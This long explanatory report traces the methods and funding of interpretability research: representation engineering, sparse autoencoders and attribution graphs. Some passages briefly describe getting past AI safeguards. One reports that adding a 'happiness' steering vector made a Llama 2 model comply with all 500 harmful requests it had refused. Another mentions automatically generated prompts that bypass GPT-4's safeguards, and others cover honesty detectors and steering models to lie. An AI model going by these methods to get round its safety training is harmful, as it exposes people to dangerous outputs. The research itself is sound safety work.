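For truthfulness, the prompt asks the model to consider how truthful an answer is, and the team pair the answers at random. Some differences therefore point from a false answer to a true one, and others the opposite way. Averaging them would mostly cancel them out, but principal component analysis finds the same line whichever way they point. The team call the method unsupervised because this step needs no labels. They need a few labelled examples afterwards to learn which end of the line means "true" and which layer works best.

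They tried this on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the usual procedure picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The largest Llama 2 Chat model, with 70 billion weights, got 29.9% right that way, and up to 69.8% when the team picked the answer with the highest truthfulness score. They concluded that the model often knows the right answer but gives another, which they call dishonesty.

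That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. A model that finds a popular misconception probable may just be predicting what people write. The team also asked the same model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale, and it reached 59.2% without anyone reading its activations. For the version with 13 billion weights, asking gave 50.3% and reading the activations gave between 49.6% and 54.2%. In these two models, much of the gain came from asking a better question. Reading the activations helped a lot only in the smallest model, where it gave at least 55.0%, compared with 32.2% from asking.

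The team also built a lie detector from the honesty scores. It responded to deliberate lies and invented facts, but it also responded when a model was only considering the consequences of lying. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text.

### From reading to control

Adding the reading vector to the activations is ordinary steering. Zou and colleagues also tried two more elaborate methods. The first computes a new contrast vector for each input. The model processes the input once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and the difference in activations becomes the steering vector. The second, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains a small set of extra weights until the model's activations resemble steered activations, so the model needs no extra computation when it runs.

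They compared these methods on the same multiple-choice questions, using two sizes of Llama 2 Chat:

| Method | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The best result, a gain of 18.1 percentage points, takes more than three times the computation of running the model normally. The fixed reading vector did little better than activation addition in the smaller model, so most of the improvement came from fitting the change to each input or from training.

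Multiple-choice scores may also make the method look more effective than it is. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a study of inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition in which multiple-choice tests overstated success compared with open-ended answers. That study did not cover the methods in the table, but the same problem could affect them.

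The memorisation experiment had better controls. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights completed 89.3% of more than 100 famous quotations word for word. The team found a direction for memorised text by comparing the opening lines of well-known books with imitations by GPT-4. When they subtracted it, exact matches fell to 37.9%. Subtracting a direction taken from other famous quotations worked less well, leaving 47.6%. When they shuffled the entries of the book-based direction at random before subtracting it, the model still completed 87.4%, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to prevent recitation. The model's accuracy in dating well-known historical events barely changed, from 97.2% to 96.2%. Dates are a narrow test of knowledge, but the result suggests that reciting a text and knowing a fact are partly separate in the model.

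Control can also make a model less safe. A Llama 2 model that had refused all 500 harmful requests in a test set complied with every one when researchers added a vector for happiness.

### How much was new?

Researchers had been training classifiers on activations for years, and several groups had already steered language models. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to characterise an "emerging area". They say their work differs from earlier work on steering because it combines reading with control and trains models on their representations.

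Their main employer, the Center for AI Safety (2023), made a stronger claim in its review of the year, calling the work the first paper to control a model's internals to make it lie or be honest. That claim is hard to defend without a narrow definition of honesty. Li's team at Harvard had used steering to make a model more truthful in June, and Panickssery had written posts about steering for honesty. Zou and colleagues cite both. They distinguish truthfulness (avoiding false statements) from honesty (stating what one believes), but the overlap is large.

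Later researchers mostly treat the paper as one of several starting points. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) began its literature search from three "seminal papers" by the teams of Zou, Turner and Li. *REVEAL* (2026) credits Zou's team with organising the subject into reading and control. *ASA* (2026) is more critical, arguing that most studies in the area cover single concepts or narrow tasks, and that later layers can weaken a change before it affects what the model does. Zou's team introduced the name, LoRRA and a new range of applications, but the basic operation already existed.

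Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits can't fully explain neural networks, partly because some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers. That evidence is less decisive than they suggest, because Redwood's team found similar resilience in GPT-2 small and could still describe it in terms of particular backup heads.

### The forerunner at Berkeley

The search for an internal record of truth had begun a year earlier. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They saved the activations for both and subtracted the average of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves would not give the answer away. They then trained a small classifier to give each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for the "Yes"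 version and p₋ for the "No" version. The training used no correct answers. It minimised

loss = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the classifier from assigning 0.5 to everything. For example, if p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

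Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. The method doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one, so the team used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair would satisfy the loss as well as truth does.

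Burns and colleagues also tried using the first principal component of the differences between paired activations, and got 70.1% accuracy. Zou's team later made the same calculation central to their method, using prompts that name the concept. On six sets of questions, with one of the models Burns's team had used, they reported an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 69% for Burns's main method.

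The funding for this forerunner is easier to trace. An Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship supported Collin Burns, according to the acknowledgments. Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt worked at Berkeley, as Burns did, and Haotian Ye worked at Peking University, so the universities probably funded the other three. The team also thanked Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggestions and "resources" early in the project. "Resources" may mean computing time, but the word is too vague to treat as evidence of funding.

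### Who funded the Center for AI Safety?

*Representation Engineering* has 21 authors. Eleven list the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, as an affiliation, and four of them also list a university. Nine others list only a university, and one lists EleutherAI. The centre is the most likely direct funder, and most of its early income came from two sources.

| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose |
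|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | May to September 2022 | $6.5 million | Not known |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, a workshop and prizes |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023 | $1,455,200 | "Sciences" |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | Final "exit grant" |

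The FTX figure comes from the bankrupt exchange's lawyers, as reported in crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. It is supported by the centre's tax filing for 2022, which shows total contributions of $6,658,500 according to Cause IQ, a compiler of such filings. FTX therefore probably supplied about 98% of the centre's income that year. Open Philanthropy's grant of November 2022 can't be part of that total, because the grant and the FTX money together far exceed it. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists the grant under 2023, along with the April grant and the money from the Silicon Valley foundation, which passes on gifts from individual donors.

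FTX therefore paid this nonprofit, whereas Redwood never received its award. In October 2023, FTX's new management asked a court for permission to demand the centre's records of the payments. It is unclear whether the centre returned any of the money.

The dates suggest that Open Philanthropy was the main funder of this paper. Most of the experiments used Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, so the team must have run them between then and October. By then Open Philanthropy had awarded the centre $9,185,729 in general support, which came ultimately from Moskovitz and Tuna. Some FTX money may have been left over from the year before. The exit grant came in the month the paper appeared, too late to have paid for much of it.

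The centre probably paid a smaller share of the salaries than the number of authors who list it suggests. In a later appeal for donations on Manifund, the centre cited the paper as part of its record but said it had the equivalent of only 3.5 full-time researchers, plus several interns, and relied on collaborations. Some of the eleven must have been students, interns or visitors, whose living costs a university or fellowship may have covered. The paper mentions no public grants, so affiliations are the only evidence that universities contributed.

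The evidence on who provided computing is better. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page offers free use of 256 Nvidia A100 processors, and its list of supported research includes an entry with the same 21 authors as the paper. That counts as "stated by the funder", and for authors outside the centre the help was in kind. The centre launched the cluster in February 2023, and it had about 200 users by November. Of the laboratories that replied to the centre's user survey, 70% said their project would have been impossible at the same scale without the cluster.

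Nobody has stated who paid for the cluster. The centre runs it as one of its charitable programmes, so general donations probably covered it in 2023. Outside researchers who apply now need a grant from Schmidt Sciences, but that rule came later and doesn't show who originally paid for the machines. Representation engineering belongs under philanthropic grants, probably with an academic contribution.

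### From safety training to Gray Swan

LoRRA was a step towards using representations in safety training. In text-based games designed to tempt players into bad behaviour, the team used it to make the smaller Llama 2 model act less immorally and seek less power. The model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5, while its game score hardly changed. In its Manifund appeal, the centre sought money to develop tests for this kind of control, and for a new defence against prompts that trick models into ignoring their safety training.

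Three of the paper's authors, Andy Zou, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, later founded Gray Swan, a company whose products monitor AI systems for dangerous behaviour and attack them to find weaknesses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its services. It raised $40 million in May 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona, as Link (2026) reports in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*.

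Gray Swan is only partly a case of philanthropic research turning commercial. Zou listed the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University on the paper, but Fredrikson and Kolter listed only Carnegie Mellon. Link traces the company to research at the university without mentioning the centre. The description of the products does not show that they use representation engineering.

In 2023, the three founders and others found a way to automatically generate prompts that bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Their paper on this is much closer to what Gray Swan sells than the representation engineering paper is. The team ran the research on the centre's free cluster, so donors subsidised work that helped prepare the founders for this business. The investors' $40 million came almost three years later and paid for neither paper.

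## Who paid for sparse autoencoders?

Investors paid for some early work on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, a London start-up. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a language model's activations into more readable parts. Conjecture published its first results in December 2022. By October 2023, a team at Anthropic and a separate group funded mainly by grants had both used the method to find readable features in language models. In 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied it to much larger models, using far more computing power than the grant-funded group had used.

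### Rewriting activations as a short sum

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features that a network stores in superposition. It rewrites a list of activations, x, as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by a strength:

x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

The directions f₁ to fₙ form a dictionary, which usually has more entries than x has numbers. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths should be zero for any one input.

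The autoencoder calculates the strengths in one step, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M is a table of weights and b a list of offsets. It then adds up the directions to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by α.

Suppose the activations are (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 2.8α for the pair and 2α for the single direction, so the loss is lower with one active feature.

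The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. With α = 1, using the third direction at its correct strength of 2 gives a loss of 2. Reducing the strength to 1.5 adds an error of 0.25 but cuts the penalty to 1.5, for a total loss of 1.75.

### Forerunners in neuroscience and language research

The idea behind sparse autoencoders comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the brain's visual cortex represents each image with a few active cells out of a very large population. Language researchers later used similar methods to split word embeddings into simpler meanings.

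Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended this to the activations of a transformer. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, a language model from Google. One feature responded to "left" as a verb, as in "he left the building". A simple classifier using only that feature's strength separated the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%. A version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. Other features responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", or to any passage that repeated itself.

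Most of the central idea was therefore in print before Anthropic's paper on superposition. But Yun and colleagues found each feature's strength with an iterative procedure that could take 1,000 steps, while an autoencoder needs one. They also chose most of their examples by hand, so their paper doesn't establish how readable a typical feature was.

The four authors worked at Facebook, Berkeley and New York University, and two of them had posts at both Facebook and a university. Facebook and the universities probably shared the cost, though the only evidence is where the authors worked. One of the four, Olshausen, worked at Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience, which is separate from Redwood Research.

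### The report from Conjecture

The autoencoder version reached interpretability researchers through Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted in December 2022. They were responding to Anthropic's superposition paper, published three months earlier.

The team made artificial activations from features they had chosen, with twice as many features as dimensions, and checked whether an autoencoder could find those features. It did, which slightly surprised them because it could have reconstructed the data well using the wrong directions. The result held across an almost tenfold range of α and for dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary.

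The method worked much less well on a small six-layer language model. The team's checks gave different patterns than they had on the artificial data, so the team couldn't tell whether the features were real. They very tentatively estimated that the model held more than 100,000 features, and warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training the models had. Sharkey later regretted publishing that estimate because readers took it too seriously. He suspected that the team hadn't trained the autoencoders for long enough.

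The post describes the research as part of Conjecture's work, so the company paid for it. When Conjecture launched in April 2022, it named seven of its backers: Bankman-Fried, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Arthur Breitman, Daniel Gross, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The investment firm Plural also backed it, through Ian Hogarth. Conjecture took in roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly as commercial investment.

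Conjecture was funded by venture capital rather than philanthropy, even though its purpose was AI alignment research. Bankman-Fried had invested in both Conjecture and Anthropic, but FTX collapsed a month before the report came out.

Conjecture published its findings quickly but, as the work's commercial owner, did not release the code. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) rewrote the experiment with artificial data and released its own version that June so that others could build on it. By then Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had left Conjecture.

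### Results from the grant-funded group

Some of the people who replicated Conjecture's work then tested the method on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted their results in September 2023 in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Sharkey supervised the work. They used two models from the free Pythia series, with 70 million and 410 million weights. The 2024 conference version lists the authors in a different order, so the paper also appears as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

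They judged thousands of features by having GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and write a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's strength in other passages. Each description's score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. The descriptions of the first five features in one dictionary ranged from useful to worthless, with scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

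On average, the features scored well above individual activations, random directions and directions found by principal component analysis. The advantage was clearest in the early layers and almost disappeared in the last. The autoencoders may work less well there, or the scoring may be at fault, since GPT-4 saw only the text that activated a feature, not the feature's effect on the output.

The team also tested its features on the indirect-object task that Redwood had studied. They ran a model on one sentence, then edited its activations to make it behave as if it had read a different name. Changing a few autoencoder features was enough, and it took fewer edits than changing principal components. The features therefore captured something the model used, as well as patterns in the text.

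The autoencoders still lost a good deal of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning it predicted text much worse. No value of α stood out as best. Making the dictionary sparser always made it simpler but less accurate, which suggests that there may be no single correct list of features.

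### Anthropic's one-layer model

On 4 October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a much longer study of a much simpler model. The model had one layer with 512 neurons. The team trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion lists of neuron activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and no single neuron served the same function.

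The team chose that example because it was easy to check. To assess more typical features, Adam Jermyn scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. A score above 8 meant he found a feature quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Jermyn was an author of the paper, but automated tests also ranked features above neurons. Claude was right 74% of the time when it used a written description of a feature to pick out the tokens that the feature made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

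The reconstruction preserved 79% of what the neurons contributed to the model's predictions with 4,096 features, and 94.5% with 131,072. Larger dictionaries also split features into narrower ones. One feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the "correct" number of features may not be well defined.

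### Who was first?

The two papers came out within weeks of each other, and neither replicates the other. Cunningham's group published first and worked on models with several layers. Anthropic's team tested the features much more thoroughly, but only in one layer, and cited Cunningham's results as a sign that their own findings would extend to larger models.

Their common source was Conjecture. Trenton Bricken, Anthropic's lead author, had commented on a draft of the interim report and replicated its experiment with artificial data by June 2023. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was still treating them as one of several options. Sharkey later guessed that the report had brought the research forward by 0.1 to 4 months, a modest claim given that he had a reason to make a larger one.

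Anthropic's earlier paper on superposition had prompted Conjecture's work. A company, a start-up and a group of grant recipients had all contributed before the research involved a large model.

### The best-documented funding statement

Cunningham and colleagues describe their support in more detail than the authors of any other landmark paper so far.

| Recipient | Support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
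| Logan Riggs | Long-Term Future Fund | Stated in the paper |
| Robert Huben | Open Philanthropy grant | Stated in the paper |
| Hoagy Cunningham | MATS, with funding from AI Safety Support | Stated in the paper |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | Inferred from the employer |
| Aidan Ewart | No indication | Unknown |
| The project | Computing from CoreWeave, through EleutherAI | Stated in the paper |
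| The project | Credits for using OpenAI's models | Stated in the paper |

They give no amounts. The wording also leaves unclear whether AI Safety Support, a nonprofit, paid Cunningham himself or only the programme. Even so, philanthropy clearly paid for much of the researchers' time. Some of Riggs's money probably also came from Open Philanthropy, because it was a major donor to the Long-Term Future Fund.

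Companies provided most of the computing resources as in-kind support. CoreWeave donated computing power, which it normally rents out, and OpenAI gave the credits that the team needed to score features with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI's help was probably more important for this design, because scoring each feature took many calls to its models.

EleutherAI, which three of the authors list as an affiliation, began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build open language models. It trained the Pythia models and released them for anyone to study. In early 2023 it became a nonprofit, backed by the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, who had also invested in Conjecture. Most of Conjecture's founders and early staff had come from EleutherAI. EleutherAI's donors received no shares, so their money counts as philanthropy even where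 it came from a company.

### Anthropic's payroll and a declined fellowship

Anthropic's 2023 paper lists the company as the affiliation of all 24 authors, so Anthropic almost certainly paid for the work. But one of them, Bricken, was also a doctoral student at Harvard, and the paper became a chapter of his thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025). In the acknowledgments, he thanks his adviser for supporting him even when he turned down a US National Science Foundation fellowship to take a residency at Anthropic.

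If he had accepted the fellowship, government money might have supported his research in those years. It isn't clear that he would have worked on the same problem at Harvard, or had the computing power for it. Academic research still shaped his work at Anthropic. He had been a visiting researcher at Olshausen's centre in Berkeley, and describes the autoencoder work as building directly on research into how the brain represents images.

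Jermyn had also moved, from independent research with no known funder in 2022, when he replicated the superposition results, to a job at Anthropic a year later.

### The companies scale up

Bricken and colleagues expected the next stage to be expensive. They calculated that an autoencoder for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion weights. Like Conjecture, they thought training it might cost more than training the model it was meant to explain. They added that AI companies were well placed to solve problems of engineering and scale.

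Three companies tried sparse autoencoders on large language models in 2024. In May, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, although about 65% never became active. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the team set that feature's strength far above its normal range, Claude described itself as the bridge.

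In June, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Instead of using the penalty, they kept a fixed number of the largest feature strengths and set the rest to zero, which avoids the underestimation described above. The reconstruction still missed so much that, when it replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

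Google DeepMind, by contrast, released its autoencoders to the public. Its Gemma Scope collection, published that summer, has more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Tom Lieberum and Neel Nanda, who had studied grokking with support from FTX, worked on it as DeepMind employees.

The gap in computing between the outside researchers and the companies was enormous:

| Team | Model | Largest dictionary | Activation lists used in training |
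|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia, 70 million and 410 million weights | 4,096 features for the smaller model | 5–50 million |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | 131,072 features | 8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million features | 40 billion |

Cunningham and colleagues could train an autoencoder in under an hour on a single Nvidia A40 processor. In the same year, Anthropic used 160 to 1,600 times as many activation vectors as they did.

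The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of features times the number of examples. By that measure, OpenAI's run was about 3 million times as large as the largest run Cunningham's group could have done, given the figures in the table, or about 1 million times if they went through their data three times. This is a rough estimate. GPT-4's activation lists are probably much longer than Pythia's, which would widen the gap, but OpenAI's method skips some of the arithmetic, which would narrow it.

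Early fears about cost look too pessimistic so far. Google DeepMind estimated that all of Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. But none of the three companies claimed to have found all of a large model's features, and finding them all might take a far larger dictionary.

AI labs paid for the large-scale work on sparse autoencoders from their own budgets. Outside money could not easily have replaced this funding, because Claude and GPT-4 are closed models. The smaller-scale results came from academic and company research on BERT, work at Conjecture funded by venture capital, and work by Cunningham's team, most of whom were funded by philanthropy.

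### Doubts about the method

Later criticism concerned both what the features mean and whether they are useful. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reported that standard quality scores were broadly similar for trained transformers and those with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score alone can't show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

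Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model and reached a more favourable conclusion. After shuffling its weights, they found many features for single words but could make little sense of the others. The two findings are compatible, because the scores may not distinguish a trained network from a random one even when a person reading the features would notice a difference.

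In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from a practical test of sparse autoencoders, in which they used the autoencoders' features as the input to simple classifiers called probes. On kinds of text that differed from the training examples, these probes did worse than probes trained directly on the model's activations. The team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, less than a year after the group had released the largest public collection of them.

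Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues argue in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) that the training is partly at fault. An autoencoder's penalty can fall when a narrow feature takes over part of what a broad one covers. A feature for words beginning with S, for example, may end up covering only the short ones. To discourage this, the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "…", which breaks up words that usually occur together.

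Performance on unfamiliar text improved by about 1.5% for a small Pythia model and 2.4% for a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, but probes on the original activations still did better. The US Department of Energy paid for this work through Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Companies and donors had funded the method's earlier development.

It's also unclear how many features have a simple meaning. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose weights point to a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". About 24% of features met this test in the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model and 26% in the 9-billion-weight one. The exact share depends on the thresholds they chose, and a feature that fails may still do something useful, such as directing attention. But a system that describes every feature in words will probably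 give many of them a meaning they don't have.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), the broadest assessment, reviewed 138 studies and found that many disagreements arose because teams made different comparisons. For instance, some teams reported that classifiers using autoencoder features beat those using ordinary activations, but the advantage shrank when another team used a better classifier on the ordinary activations.

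In a test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language, steering with an average difference in activations scored 84.5. The same approach with autoencoder features, which takes more work to set up, scored only 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend starting with simpler tools when researchers already know what they want to detect or change. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders in exploration, where researchers don't know in advance which features to look for and can use one dictionary for many questions. This fits the evidence fairly well, because the negative results mostly concern known targets, and a probe for a known target can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to label.

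Sharkey's review of the interim report also named the limitation that a dictionary lists features but doesn't show how they interact. Cunningham and colleagues had tried to explain these interactions on a small scale in 2023. They took a feature that predicts a closing bracket and ablated features in the previous layer one at a time to find which ones it depended on. They could repeat this layer by layer, but each step covered only one target feature.

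## Who paid for attribution graphs?

Anthropic paid for attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another while a language model answers a single prompt. In March 2025 it published two papers that used them to trace whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it. By then Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in the company. But researchers funded by grants and universities had developed several of the techniques behind the papers.

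### Replacing the neurons

It is hard to trace how one sparse autoencoder feature affects another, because an MLP block usually lies between them and a feature may act through thousands of the block's neurons at once.

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP block. It takes the same input, x, and tries to produce the same output, using a much larger set of features of which only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

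loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ × total feature strength

where λ sets how heavily the training penalises active features.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the model's activations. The direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is then easy to calculate:

contribution = strength of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

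Suppose the earlier feature has a strength of 3 and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8), and the later one has an encoder direction of (1, 0.5). The dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the contribution is 3 × 1 = 3. Only the strength depends on the prompt; the dot product is fixed once training ends, so it describes a connection that holds for every input.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can add to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. The same feature therefore doesn't have to be represented again in every layer. On one prompt, this design shortened the average path between the input and the answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. It also makes the transcoder much bigger, because a model with 26 layers needs 351 tables of output weights instead of 26.

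### Drawing the graph

To study a particular prompt, the researchers build a version of the model that they can analyse as a simple network:

1. They replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each head reads from, and some rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model. If these could change, the contributions of different features would no longer simply add up.
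3. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output.

This version gives exactly the same answer as the original model on that prompt because the error terms add back whatever the features miss, so the match is no evidence that the features explain the answer.

The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. An arrow shows one node's direct contribution to another, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows with little influence on the answer. With the usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

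### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues found signs of both a two-step path and a direct one. In their graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", skipping Texas.

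Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, the team checked it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Haiku therefore uses an intermediate step for the state, although the test doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes.

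In another example, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features could make the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The team found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

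### How much do the graphs leave out?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

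The substitute does much worse without the error terms and frozen values. The substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original half the time. That test was fairly demanding because it left out tokens that the original had predicted with at least 80% confidence. But Barez and colleagues warn that the figure comes from a small model and short texts, so it may not hold for other models or unfamiliar prompts. The largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's.

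The substitute model could also produce a good reconstruction through a different mechanism from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

The largest gap in attribution graphs is that they can't explain why an attention head attends to one word rather than another, because the attention patterns are frozen. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before. The older account of induction heads explains this step, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a regression here.

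### Who developed the techniques?

Redwood's team had found the indirect-object-identification circuit by testing connections one at a time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated that search. The program works backwards from the output and replaces the activations passing along each connection with those from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, the program permanently deletes the connection.

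One test was the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The program kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. It tended to miss the negative name-mover heads in Redwood's circuit, and its results depended heavily on the settings.

Running the model again for every connection is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a small change in each activation:

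estimated effect = gradient × (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt)

According to Barez and colleagues, this takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many connections there are. The estimate can be wrong when the model responds differently to a large change than to a small one. In a 2023 post, Neel Nanda described the technique as a project he had worked on at Anthropic and later tidied up in his own time.

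In March 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues combined this kind of estimate with sparse autoencoders to find circuits made of readable features instead of whole attention heads. They used these sparse feature circuits to study tasks such as subject-verb agreement. But because they kept the model's MLP blocks, the connections they found held only for the inputs they had tested.

Dunefsky and colleagues showed three months later that transcoders could remove this limitation. In a blind comparison, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. They then tried to work out what some features did from their connections, without reading the text that activated them. One feature in GPT-2 small depended on surnames, years, an opening bracket and a semicolon, so they guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations. The text that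 activated it, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed the guess.

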